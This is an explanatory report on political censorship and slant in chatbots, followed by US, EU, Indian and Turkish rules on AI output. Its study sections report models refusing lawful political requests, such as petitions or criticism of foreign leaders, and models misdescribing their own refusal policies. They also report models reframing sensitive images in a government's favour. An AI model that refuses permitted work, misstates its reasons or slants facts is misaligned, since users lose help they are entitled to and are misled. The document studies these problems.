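Refusal rates alone can mislead. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including recent versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They first asked whether the Chinese models were especially reluctant to help with harmful political requests, compared with equally harmful non-political ones. The Chinese models' extra reluctance came to 18 percentage points, but with only four models from each country, this could easily have been chance. It disappeared when the researchers excluded the two most permissive American models.

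Their other experiments changed one detail of a request at a time, which gave much clearer results. All the requests were about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. The researchers changed only the place names and the word for the government, to set the activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Separately, they varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express an opinion.

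| Request, in English | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for instance, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to draw one up for the same petition in China. General caution would not explain the difference.

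The second result resembles what political scientists found on Chinese social media in the early 2010s, when censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise. The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to praise it.

The models are less selective than those censors were, however. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such requests rather than answer them, three of the four models correctly classified them as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could draw the distinction but did not act on it when answering. Companies probably prefer their models to refuse too much, though the experiment cannot rule out that the refusals are a side effect of other safety training.

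*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found a similar pattern on the single issue of Taiwan, but its scores need more careful interpretation. Ko put ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", to 17 models in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini answered every question acceptably. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, so the test measures agreement with Taiwan's government as much as independence from China's. An answer that set out both governments' claims and endorsed neither could fail.

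Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models changed their stance depending on the language, but the published scores differ for only 12. Three Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, which Ko takes as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. For two, the difference was a single question. The third, DeepSeek Chat, passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English. Ko calls this statistically significant (p = 0.046), but an exact version of the same test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125. The finding that Chinese models reject Taiwan's statehood is solid, but there is little evidence for the theory about foreign propaganda.

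### From refusing to reframing

A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but newer Chinese models seem more inclined to give a fluent answer that contains the Chinese government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested seven Chinese models and two others, all able to interpret pictures, mostly by asking them to describe politically sensitive photographs, and collected 21,708 answers. Two other AI models judged whether each answer refused and, separately, whether it advanced the government's account. One answer, for example, described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade".

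Across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that advanced the official account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4%, then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4%, then 2.0%, before rising to 4.6% in the newest generation. The typical answer also became about four times longer.

The pattern is striking, but it comes from four small models by one company. A formal test for a trend falls just short of significance (p = 0.083), though significance is hard to reach with only four data points. The newest model also has a different architecture, so better training or greater fluency might explain part of the rise. Slant is also hard to judge, and three human experts agreed only moderately on which answers were slanted. When the AI judges disagreed with the human majority, it was usually by missing slanted answers rather than wrongly flagging others, so the true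 rates are probably higher.

The comparison between countries is less certain. The Chinese models advanced the official account 3.2 times as often as the others according to one AI judge, and 1.6 times as often according to the other. The evidence for an effect of language is stronger, since every model advanced the official account more often in Chinese than in English.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in text. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded the request in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels. The official test's cap on refusals may encourage such evasions, though no study has yet shown this.

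Chinese consumer apps refuse some questions and give misleading answers to others. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts put to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on about 30 topics. When the press-freedom group asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, the whole answer vanished as the app began to write Liu Xiaobo's name. DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer and more misleading replies. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". The group did not calculate rates, so its examples show that the apps can behave this way but not how often they do.

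Older methods of measurement have become less useful because they look for refusals and can miss answers that advance the official account. Pan and Xu found refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". In Yang and colleagues' data, a search for refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but under 5% of the answers that advanced the official account. A regulator or buyer who relied on refusal rates might conclude that the newer Qwen models were freer than the older ones.

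### American values in Chinese models

If the duty to uphold "core socialist values" is meant to shape a model's whole outlook, as it seems to be, it has not worked very well. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys with those of thousands of people in both countries. In one survey, respondents said how well 36 moral statements described them. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified.

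Each comparison between a model and a person used cosine similarity, which is 1 when both have the same pattern of priorities and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. All 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the average similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

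The models and the Americans both put great weight on caring for others. Both groups were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models.

The reasons probably lie in how companies build models. About half the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Developers everywhere also use similar post-training methods, which reward helpful, harmless answers. Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about how much each factor contributes, because the companies do not publish their training data.

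This is consistent with the evidence of censorship, because the surveys covered different topics. The researchers left out questions about political systems, for which the World Values Survey had no Chinese answers. Core socialist values also differ from the average Chinese person's opinions, and a model can approve of divorce without breaking any of the CAC's rules.

The two findings are consistent because of how China enforces its mandate. The official test covers a list of risks rather than a general outlook, so companies can pass it without changing what a model has learned about marriage or raising children. Changing those views would take new training data or far more post-training, and it might make the model worse at other things.

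The picture study supports this account. The Chinese models advanced the official version 18.4% of the time on sensitive images, but only 3.5% of the time on less sensitive political images, such as the standard portrait of Mao. Outside groups also removed DeepSeek-R1's censorship while keeping most of its other abilities, which would have been very hard if the censorship had run through everything the model had learned. The boundary between censored and uncensored subjects is rough, as the refusal to discuss the Great Wall shows. But a government can evidently control what a model says about a list of named subjects while leaving most of its moral outlook unchanged.

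A government that wanted to go further would have to decide which answers about family life or religion were correct and then test models for them, which China's standard does not do.

### When one country's limits reach another's models

American developers have no duty to follow Beijing's line, but their models absorb some of it from Chinese text. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in English and Chinese. Nine human judges, who did not know which answer came from which language, found the Chinese one more favourable 75% of the time. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said this depends on how you define democracy.

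The pattern extends beyond China. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports a test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. The extra-training experiment makes a causal link plausible, at least for China. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the chatbots.

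American models answering in English can also be reluctant to criticise foreign rulers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, the Board chose four targets, such as the head of state or the government in general. It ran seven prompts about each target five times on every model, collecting 13,524 answers in March 2026.

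Two of the prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. According to ABC News, Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping.

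DeepSeek's obedience to Beijing cannot explain much of this. Questions about China put to its two models made up only 4% of the requests about restrictive countries. Even if the models had refused every one, those refusals would account for less than four of the 20 percentage points.

The Oversight Board could not establish the cause. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Some models claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Western ones. Concern for users is a more sympathetic explanation, since a protest flyer could get somebody in Riyadh arrested. When the models did give an opinion on joining a protest against a restrictive government, they were more likely to advise against it, often because of the danger.

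The experiment by Liu and colleagues partly fits that explanation. The American models refused almost no requests set outside China, but they refused some requests to organise people inside it. But this caution also affects people it doesn't protect. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and through servers mostly in the United States. A refusal meant to protect people in Bangkok does not help a Thai exile in Sydney who wants a flyer.

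The Board tested only ten places and two kinds of critical writing, all in English. It reached the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters turned off, so the consumer chatbots may behave differently. The test is good evidence that a difference exists, but it does not show that any government asked for one.

### Censorship in downloaded models

The picture models Yang and colleagues tested were all downloadable, and most could run on an ordinary computer. The newest Qwen model, which gave the official version most often, is also the one developers are most likely to choose. A developer in Brazil who builds a museum guide on it might never notice when it gives that version, because the answers read smoothly.

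Censorship can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model may learn what to avoid from those answers. According to Ko's summary of work by Naseh and colleagues in 2025, censorship in DeepSeek-R1 carried over to models distilled from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* notes that the same group found much more censorship in the distilled Qwen versions than the audit found in the full R1. DeepSeek made those versions by training Qwen models from Alibaba, also a Chinese company, on R1's answers, so their refusals could come from either Qwen or R1.

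Anyone who has the weights can try to undo the censorship. Perplexity, an American search company, has offered a version of DeepSeek with fewer restrictions. But somebody has to notice it and pay for the extra training. It is also easier to check that a model has stopped refusing questions than to find every subject on which it still repeats the official account.

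## What does the US government ask of AI models?

Under President Trump, the US government now requires the AI models it buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It has also proposed using consumer law to treat hidden political slant in any company's chatbot as deception. Both are new uses of existing powers. The US has no counterpart to China's filing test, so a company doesn't need official approval of its chatbot's politics before offering it to the public. No federal standard lists subjects that a chatbot must refuse to discuss.

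### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It covers only what federal agencies buy, and it states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market. It also lists certain ideas as objectionable, which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote as "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". American conservatives regularly criticize all five.

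The order's two Unbiased AI Principles are more general. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

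The last condition makes the order milder than its title suggests. A developer may give its model a point of view if it does so openly, and the three groups note that a vendor can comply by disclosing the model's system instructions (its system prompt). The rule against encoding judgments also covers only those encoded "intentionally", so a model that picked up its politics from the web, as all models do to some extent, does not break it.

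The order's list of objectionable ideas can conflict with its demand for truth-seeking. Suppose an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. Truth-seeking requires a fair account of the research, some of which supports the idea, but a cautious vendor will notice that the president has named the idea as an example of what he does not want. Like China's Interim Measures, the order leaves the developer to decide which demand takes priority.

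### What vendors have to disclose

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, told agencies how to carry out the order. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the instructions as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every agency that buys a language model must now write the two principles into new contracts. It should also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts.

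Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (usually called a model card or system card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large developers commonly publish most of this already, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of the model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. It can ask what training took place abroad, and what the developer changed to satisfy any government other than the US federal government. The answer would cover changes made for the CAC, but also any made for the European Union or Colorado.

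Vought does not specify how many test questions to ask or what score a model needs to pass. Agencies judge compliance largely from documents, and he advises them against demanding a model's weights. He also says they should make the requirements "material" to the contract, which gives them grounds to end it if a vendor refuses to correct a fault. A vendor would therefore not normally lose its contract over one biased answer.

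The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also does not require agencies to apply the contract terms to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, and asks only that they set up checks before using those models. This gap is odd because downloaded models can carry another government's restrictions. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

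### The draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, has drafted a stricter clause. It published the first public version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March and a revised version on 17 June, after strong objections from industry. Most of the clause concerns data security and ownership, but both versions include the Unbiased AI Principles and a way to test for them.

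| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for incidental use |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | A duty to "ensure" compliance |
| Example of dogma | "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | None |
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes set out in the contract |
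| Refusals under the vendor's own policies | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Government tests | At any time, on undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government must explain its basis if it acts on the results |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for bias | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the fault, up to a preset cap |

In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins identify the neutrality provisions as the one area where the June version is stricter than the March version. The March version required contractors only to make a reasonable commercial effort to meet the neutrality duty, while the June version requires them to meet it. The June version also lists ways bias might enter a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning,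 system prompts and the documents a model looks up before answering.

The June draft is gentler on procedure. It gives vendors time to correct a fault, a limit on their liability and a right to learn why the government thought their model was biased. The original provided none of these, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out.

The government would still keep its benchmarks secret until it acted against a vendor. This prevents developers from coaching a model on the test questions, as Chinese companies can when they assemble their own question banks. But it also prevents vendors from knowing in advance what counts as a pass. The March draft allowed tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. According to Alston & Bird, companies complained that the original neutrality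 terms lacked objective standards. Learning the basis for a decision afterwards helps a vendor contest it, but comes too late to guide the model's design.

Many of the companies that would sign the clause do not build models. CGP (2026), a coalition of federal contractors, told GSA that most contractors only use language models or fit them into other systems, and generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. The June draft tries to address this by defining four roles in the supply chain, each with its own duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain that those duties must extend to developers who may have no contract with the government. A small contractor would have to persuade a company like OpenAI or Google to accept them.

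The clause need not change the chatbots the public uses. Under the March draft, the government would test each system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a developer could give federal customers different system instructions and leave the public version unchanged. Developers might still prefer to keep one version, especially if bias came from the training data, which is much more expensive to change than system instructions.

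GSA published the June text for comment before deciding whether to adopt it through formal rulemaking or as a "deviation" from the standing procurement rules (GSA, 2026). It was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August. Neither Pullin and colleagues nor Crowell & Moring, who were advising contractors on their risks that summer, mentioned any vendor that had lost a contract or paid costs for breaking the principles. By then agencies had been working under their updated procedures for only a few months.

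### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government has used its purchasing power most forcefully in a dispute that had little to do with neutrality. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the company's terms of service, which restrict how customers may use its models. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had sued by 9 March.

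This account comes from the three groups, which regard the government's actions as punishment for Anthropic's perceived politics. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed a brief supporting the company in the lawsuit. Trump's stated reason was that a private company should not dictate how the military fights, and many people who dislike his language would agree. But a customer who rejects a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else. Threatening the supplier with prosecution goes well beyond that, and it warns other developers that they might be punished for their own rules.

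GSA's March draft, which appeared a week after Trump's order, would have settled similar disputes in advance. It would have let civilian agencies use a model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing requests because of its developer's discretionary policies. It would not have required developers to retrain models or alter their weights. In June, GSA gave way on developers' safety rules by dropping the provisions on lawful use and refusals, but it kept its position on neutrality.

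### Slant as deception

Procurement terms affect only companies that want to sell to the government, while consumer law applies to nearly all AI companies. Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day in December 2025 as Vought's memorandum, directed the chairman of the FTC to explain how existing law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In response, the agency announced a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026 and published it six days later. The commissioners voted 2–0 to release it for comment.

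Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning it could affect what the consumer decides.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the agency applies this test to chatbots. In the FTC's view, AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give users what they ask for, as accurately as technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to have no hidden aim. If a developer secretly trains it to pursue one, that claim is false and the developer has misled its customers.

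The FTC adds that people rely heavily on the promise. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports the agency's figure that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. The agency's example is a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.

Suppose a user asks how many women ran large American companies in 1960. If the developer trained the model to exaggerate the number to encourage girls, the FTC would consider that deceptive. If the model gets the number wrong because it is unreliable, the FTC would not consider the error deceptive unless the company had misrepresented how often such errors happen. If the user had instead asked for a story set in a more equal 1960, an invented number would be what they wanted. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the FTC also accepts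 that models legitimately balance accuracy against other goals, such as brevity and clarity.

A company can defend itself by disclosing its aims, but a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and later advertising must not undo it. The further the model departs from ordinary expectations, the more conspicuous the disclosure has to be. The FTC does not specify wording. Arnold & Porter observe that it is also unclear whether a company could simply announce that its answers comply with the law, including laws against discrimination.

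### The claim against Colorado

The FTC's main example of a state pushing companies into deception is Colorado. The state's original AI law gave companies broad duties to avoid results that disadvantage a protected group, even when the harm came from a customer's foreseeable use of a model. Colorado has since replaced that law, but the FTC argues that the new version raises the same problem, because a developer that may be liable for a customer's discrimination has a reason to adjust its model's answers. If it does so without telling users, obeying Colorado's law is no defence. The FTC also claims that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

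The revised law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a poor example because it doesn't require false answers. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes systems not intended for such uses. The three groups explain that developers must supply documentation and that businesses using the tools must notify the people affected. When somebody sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new law divides responsibility between them, and a developer is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

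The FTC's disclosure defence also weakens its argument, because if a company can satisfy Section 5 by telling users that it has adjusted a model to reduce discrimination, it can obey both Section 5 and Colorado's law. The agency's best remaining argument would be that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Arnold & Porter suggest the agency might argue that the state pressures developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. A court would need evidence that developers were making such changes, and the case would still depend on the FTC's broad idea of what counts as distortion.

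### The case for the FTC's proposal

The FTC is right that developers can steer a chatbot without users noticing. The three groups themselves cite an update after which Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. They also accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company advertises one thing and secretly builds another. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, regards the integrity of the answers as a matter of consumer protection because people now use these systems for financial, legal and medical guidance. It also thinks the proposal overlooks part of the problem.

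The concern about state laws also has support. *Comments of the R Street Institute* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026), from a free-market think tank, cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. Purnell and Thierer argue that a company can hardly build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest large state may set the rules for the whole country. They share the FTC's low opinion of Colorado's law but oppose the statement, because they see a difference between a state ordering a company to adopt an ideology and a company choosing one for itself.

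### Is "accuracy" too vague to enforce?

Three groups, from both left and right, argue that the FTC could not apply its standard without judging the content of answers. Accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that detects tumours in scans, because doctors can check whether the tumour was there. A chatbot's individual statements can also be true or false, but the groups see no way to judge whether its behaviour as a whole is accurate, just as nobody can say whether a search engine is accurate. The FTC concedes that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

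According to Purnell and Thierer, enforcement would require officials to compare a developer's stated aims with its code and its model's answers, then decide whether the company had described its own ideology correctly. TechFreedom, another group that favours light regulation, compares this to policing encyclopedias or cable news channels, which have also promised fairness. The FTC has not enforced those promises because nobody can verify them objectively.

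The implied promise is the weakest part of the theory. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by TechFreedom, points out that under the FTC's own policy on deception, when an implied claim is not evident from what a company said, the agency needs outside evidence that consumers inferred it. According to the three groups, the FTC cites no survey or complaints to support its account of what users expect. The 90% figure suggests that people trust chatbots' answers, but it does not show what they expect of developers, because they may trust an answer out of laziness, or because checking takes too long, without believing anything about the developer's aims.

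The FTC also quotes advertisements that promise different things. xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking" companion for "unfiltered answers", and Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who chose Claude for its safety would presumably expect it to decline some requests.

The FTC has not published a detailed response to these objections. Arnold & Porter expects it to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than developers' editorial choices. That argument is strong when a company has made a specific promise, such as that its model has no political instructions, but weak when the FTC has inferred the promise and must read the model's answers to decide whether the company kept it. Whether those answers are protected speech is a separate question, and the critics think the law plainly protects them.

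### Authority and pressure

A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law, but it isn't binding, and the agency still has to persuade a court. The three groups cite a precedent from the FCC. The agency issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and three years later used its principles against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order because no statute gave the agency the authority it claimed. Public Knowledge had helped bring the original complaint.

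The groups add that a president cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. The executive order separately calls for legislation to override state laws, which suggests the administration knew a policy statement might not be enough.

Legal weakness may not matter much in practice, because an FTC investigation is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that eventually wins. A developer may prefer to remove whatever it thinks might attract one. Because the standard is so vague, that could include answers that no court would find deceptive. Purnell and Thierer expect future administrations to use the same power against views they dislike. The three groups imagine a later FTC applying it to what models say about climate science or vaccines.

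They also expect the current FTC to enforce the statement selectively. Their evidence is that the government punished Anthropic but took no action over Grok, and that the Pentagon gave xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not show that the new rules are applied unevenly, because the Pentagon announced that contract before Trump signed the order on woke AI, and the FTC proposed its theory a year later. A fairer test would be whether the FTC now investigates hidden instructions in Grok as readily as it would in Claude.

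Some of the critics would accept a narrower rule. The three groups suggest requiring developers to publish factual documents, such as model cards or system prompts. These would show users how a company steers its model without making the company describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. In a 2026 survey the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Federal agencies can already ask vendors for system prompts. In Congress, a bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, changing or removing content their systems generate.

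The FTC had apparently not adopted a final version of its statement by early December 2026. It could still bring a case under Section 5 without one.

### State attorneys general

State officials enforce their own consumer laws, and one tried a similar theory a year before the FTC did. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might deceive consumers and demanded records about how the companies shape them. The ranking was an opinion, which nobody could prove true or false, so the inquiry illustrates the danger the FTC's critics describe.

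Other states are building the capacity to investigate AI companies for different reasons. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026. Crowell & Moring report that it will lead enforcement of the state's AI safety laws. Its stated remit does not cover political slant, but its technical experts will support investigations across the office, including any that a future attorney general might open into what chatbots tell voters.

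## What do other governments require?

Governments outside China and the United States have mostly acted on particular kinds of output, such as faked sexual images or insults to a president, rather than a model's whole outlook. The European Union also requires developers to study and report the risks their products create. There is less evidence of other governments trying to make models share their politics.

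Many of the cases involve Grok, which has its own app but also replies to people publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network. Officials and journalists can see those replies, whereas most chatbots' answers are private.

### Risk duties in the European Union

Two EU laws now apply to chatbots. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines. By January 2027 OpenAI must be assessing and reducing the risks that ChatGPT spreads illegal content or harms minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

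The DSA also names media pluralism as something to protect. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. The company must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers data they can use to check its claims.

Under the DSA, OpenAI has to consider whether ChatGPT could damage an election, but nothing in the law's list of risks requires it to favour a particular party or version of history. The company also proposes its own remedies, and the Commission judges whether it was diligent. In China, by contrast, the state lists the forbidden content.

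The difference is real, but it depends partly on the Commission's restraint. "Negative effects on elections" is vague, and the Commission makes the final decision on whether a company has done enough about them. An official who thought a chatbot's answers were too favorable to a populist party could call that a risk to the election.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. The Commission's decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it does not, the Commission would have weaker grounds for regulating an answer ChatGPT gives without searching than the same answer with links.

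The other law, the AI Act, mostly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and companies have had to label deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which could give outsiders some idea of where a model's values came from. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale harms, including cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities.

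The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports.

The AI Act forbids a few things outright. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but small websites are much harder to locate and fine than a large company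 like OpenAI.

### India's two-week permit

In early 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were "fascist". The junior minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, publicly denounced the answer. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) reports that the ministry then told companies, on 1 March, to obtain explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" model. Companies also had to label such models as fallible and warn users through a pop-up.

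Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the advisory, read literally, let the government veto any of them. There was no published test for deciding which to allow.

The Indian IT ministry's requirement that companies get permission before releasing new AI models lasted two weeks. A second advisory dropped it, along with a demand that companies report on their compliance, but repeated the other duties, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* (2024). The ministry sent the second advisory to eight large services, including Google for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* notes that two Indian developers, Sarvam AI and Krutrim, did not receive it.

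The episode looks a lot like jawboning. A minister disliked one answer about a politician, and within weeks the ministry threatened to keep models off the market. The permit requirement never became a settled rule, but Google learned which kind of answer could cause it trouble in India.

In February 2026, India's government issued binding rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000 that cover synthetic media rather than opinions. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains that services must label AI-generated material, record where it came from, and remove unlawful content within three hours after it is flagged. Platforms that don't comply can lose their "safe harbour", the protection from liability for what their users post, according to Vision IAS's *Centre Notifies IT Rules Amendment* (2026).

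Remfry & Sagar's *India* (2026) describes the rules as covering audio-visual content, so Gemini's written answer about Modi would probably not need a label today. The three-hour deadline may matter more than the labels. It leaves little time to get legal advice, and a platform that could lose its legal protection will usually delete the content without waiting for any. These accounts all date from the rules' first weeks, before any enforcement.

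### Insulting the president in Turkey

Turkey has applied a law written for people to a chatbot's political answers. On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts after the authorities said they insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. The case involved about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot for 'Insulting' President Erdoğan* reports that the court relied on Article 299 of the penal code, which punishes insulting the president with up to four years in prison.

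Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that Turkey's order covered only some of Grok's content, though Mediaite and others called it a ban on Grok. The country's telecommunications regulator carried out the order.

A chatbot cannot be imprisoned, so the court could only hide what it had written. This did not change the model, which could produce a similar insult the next day.

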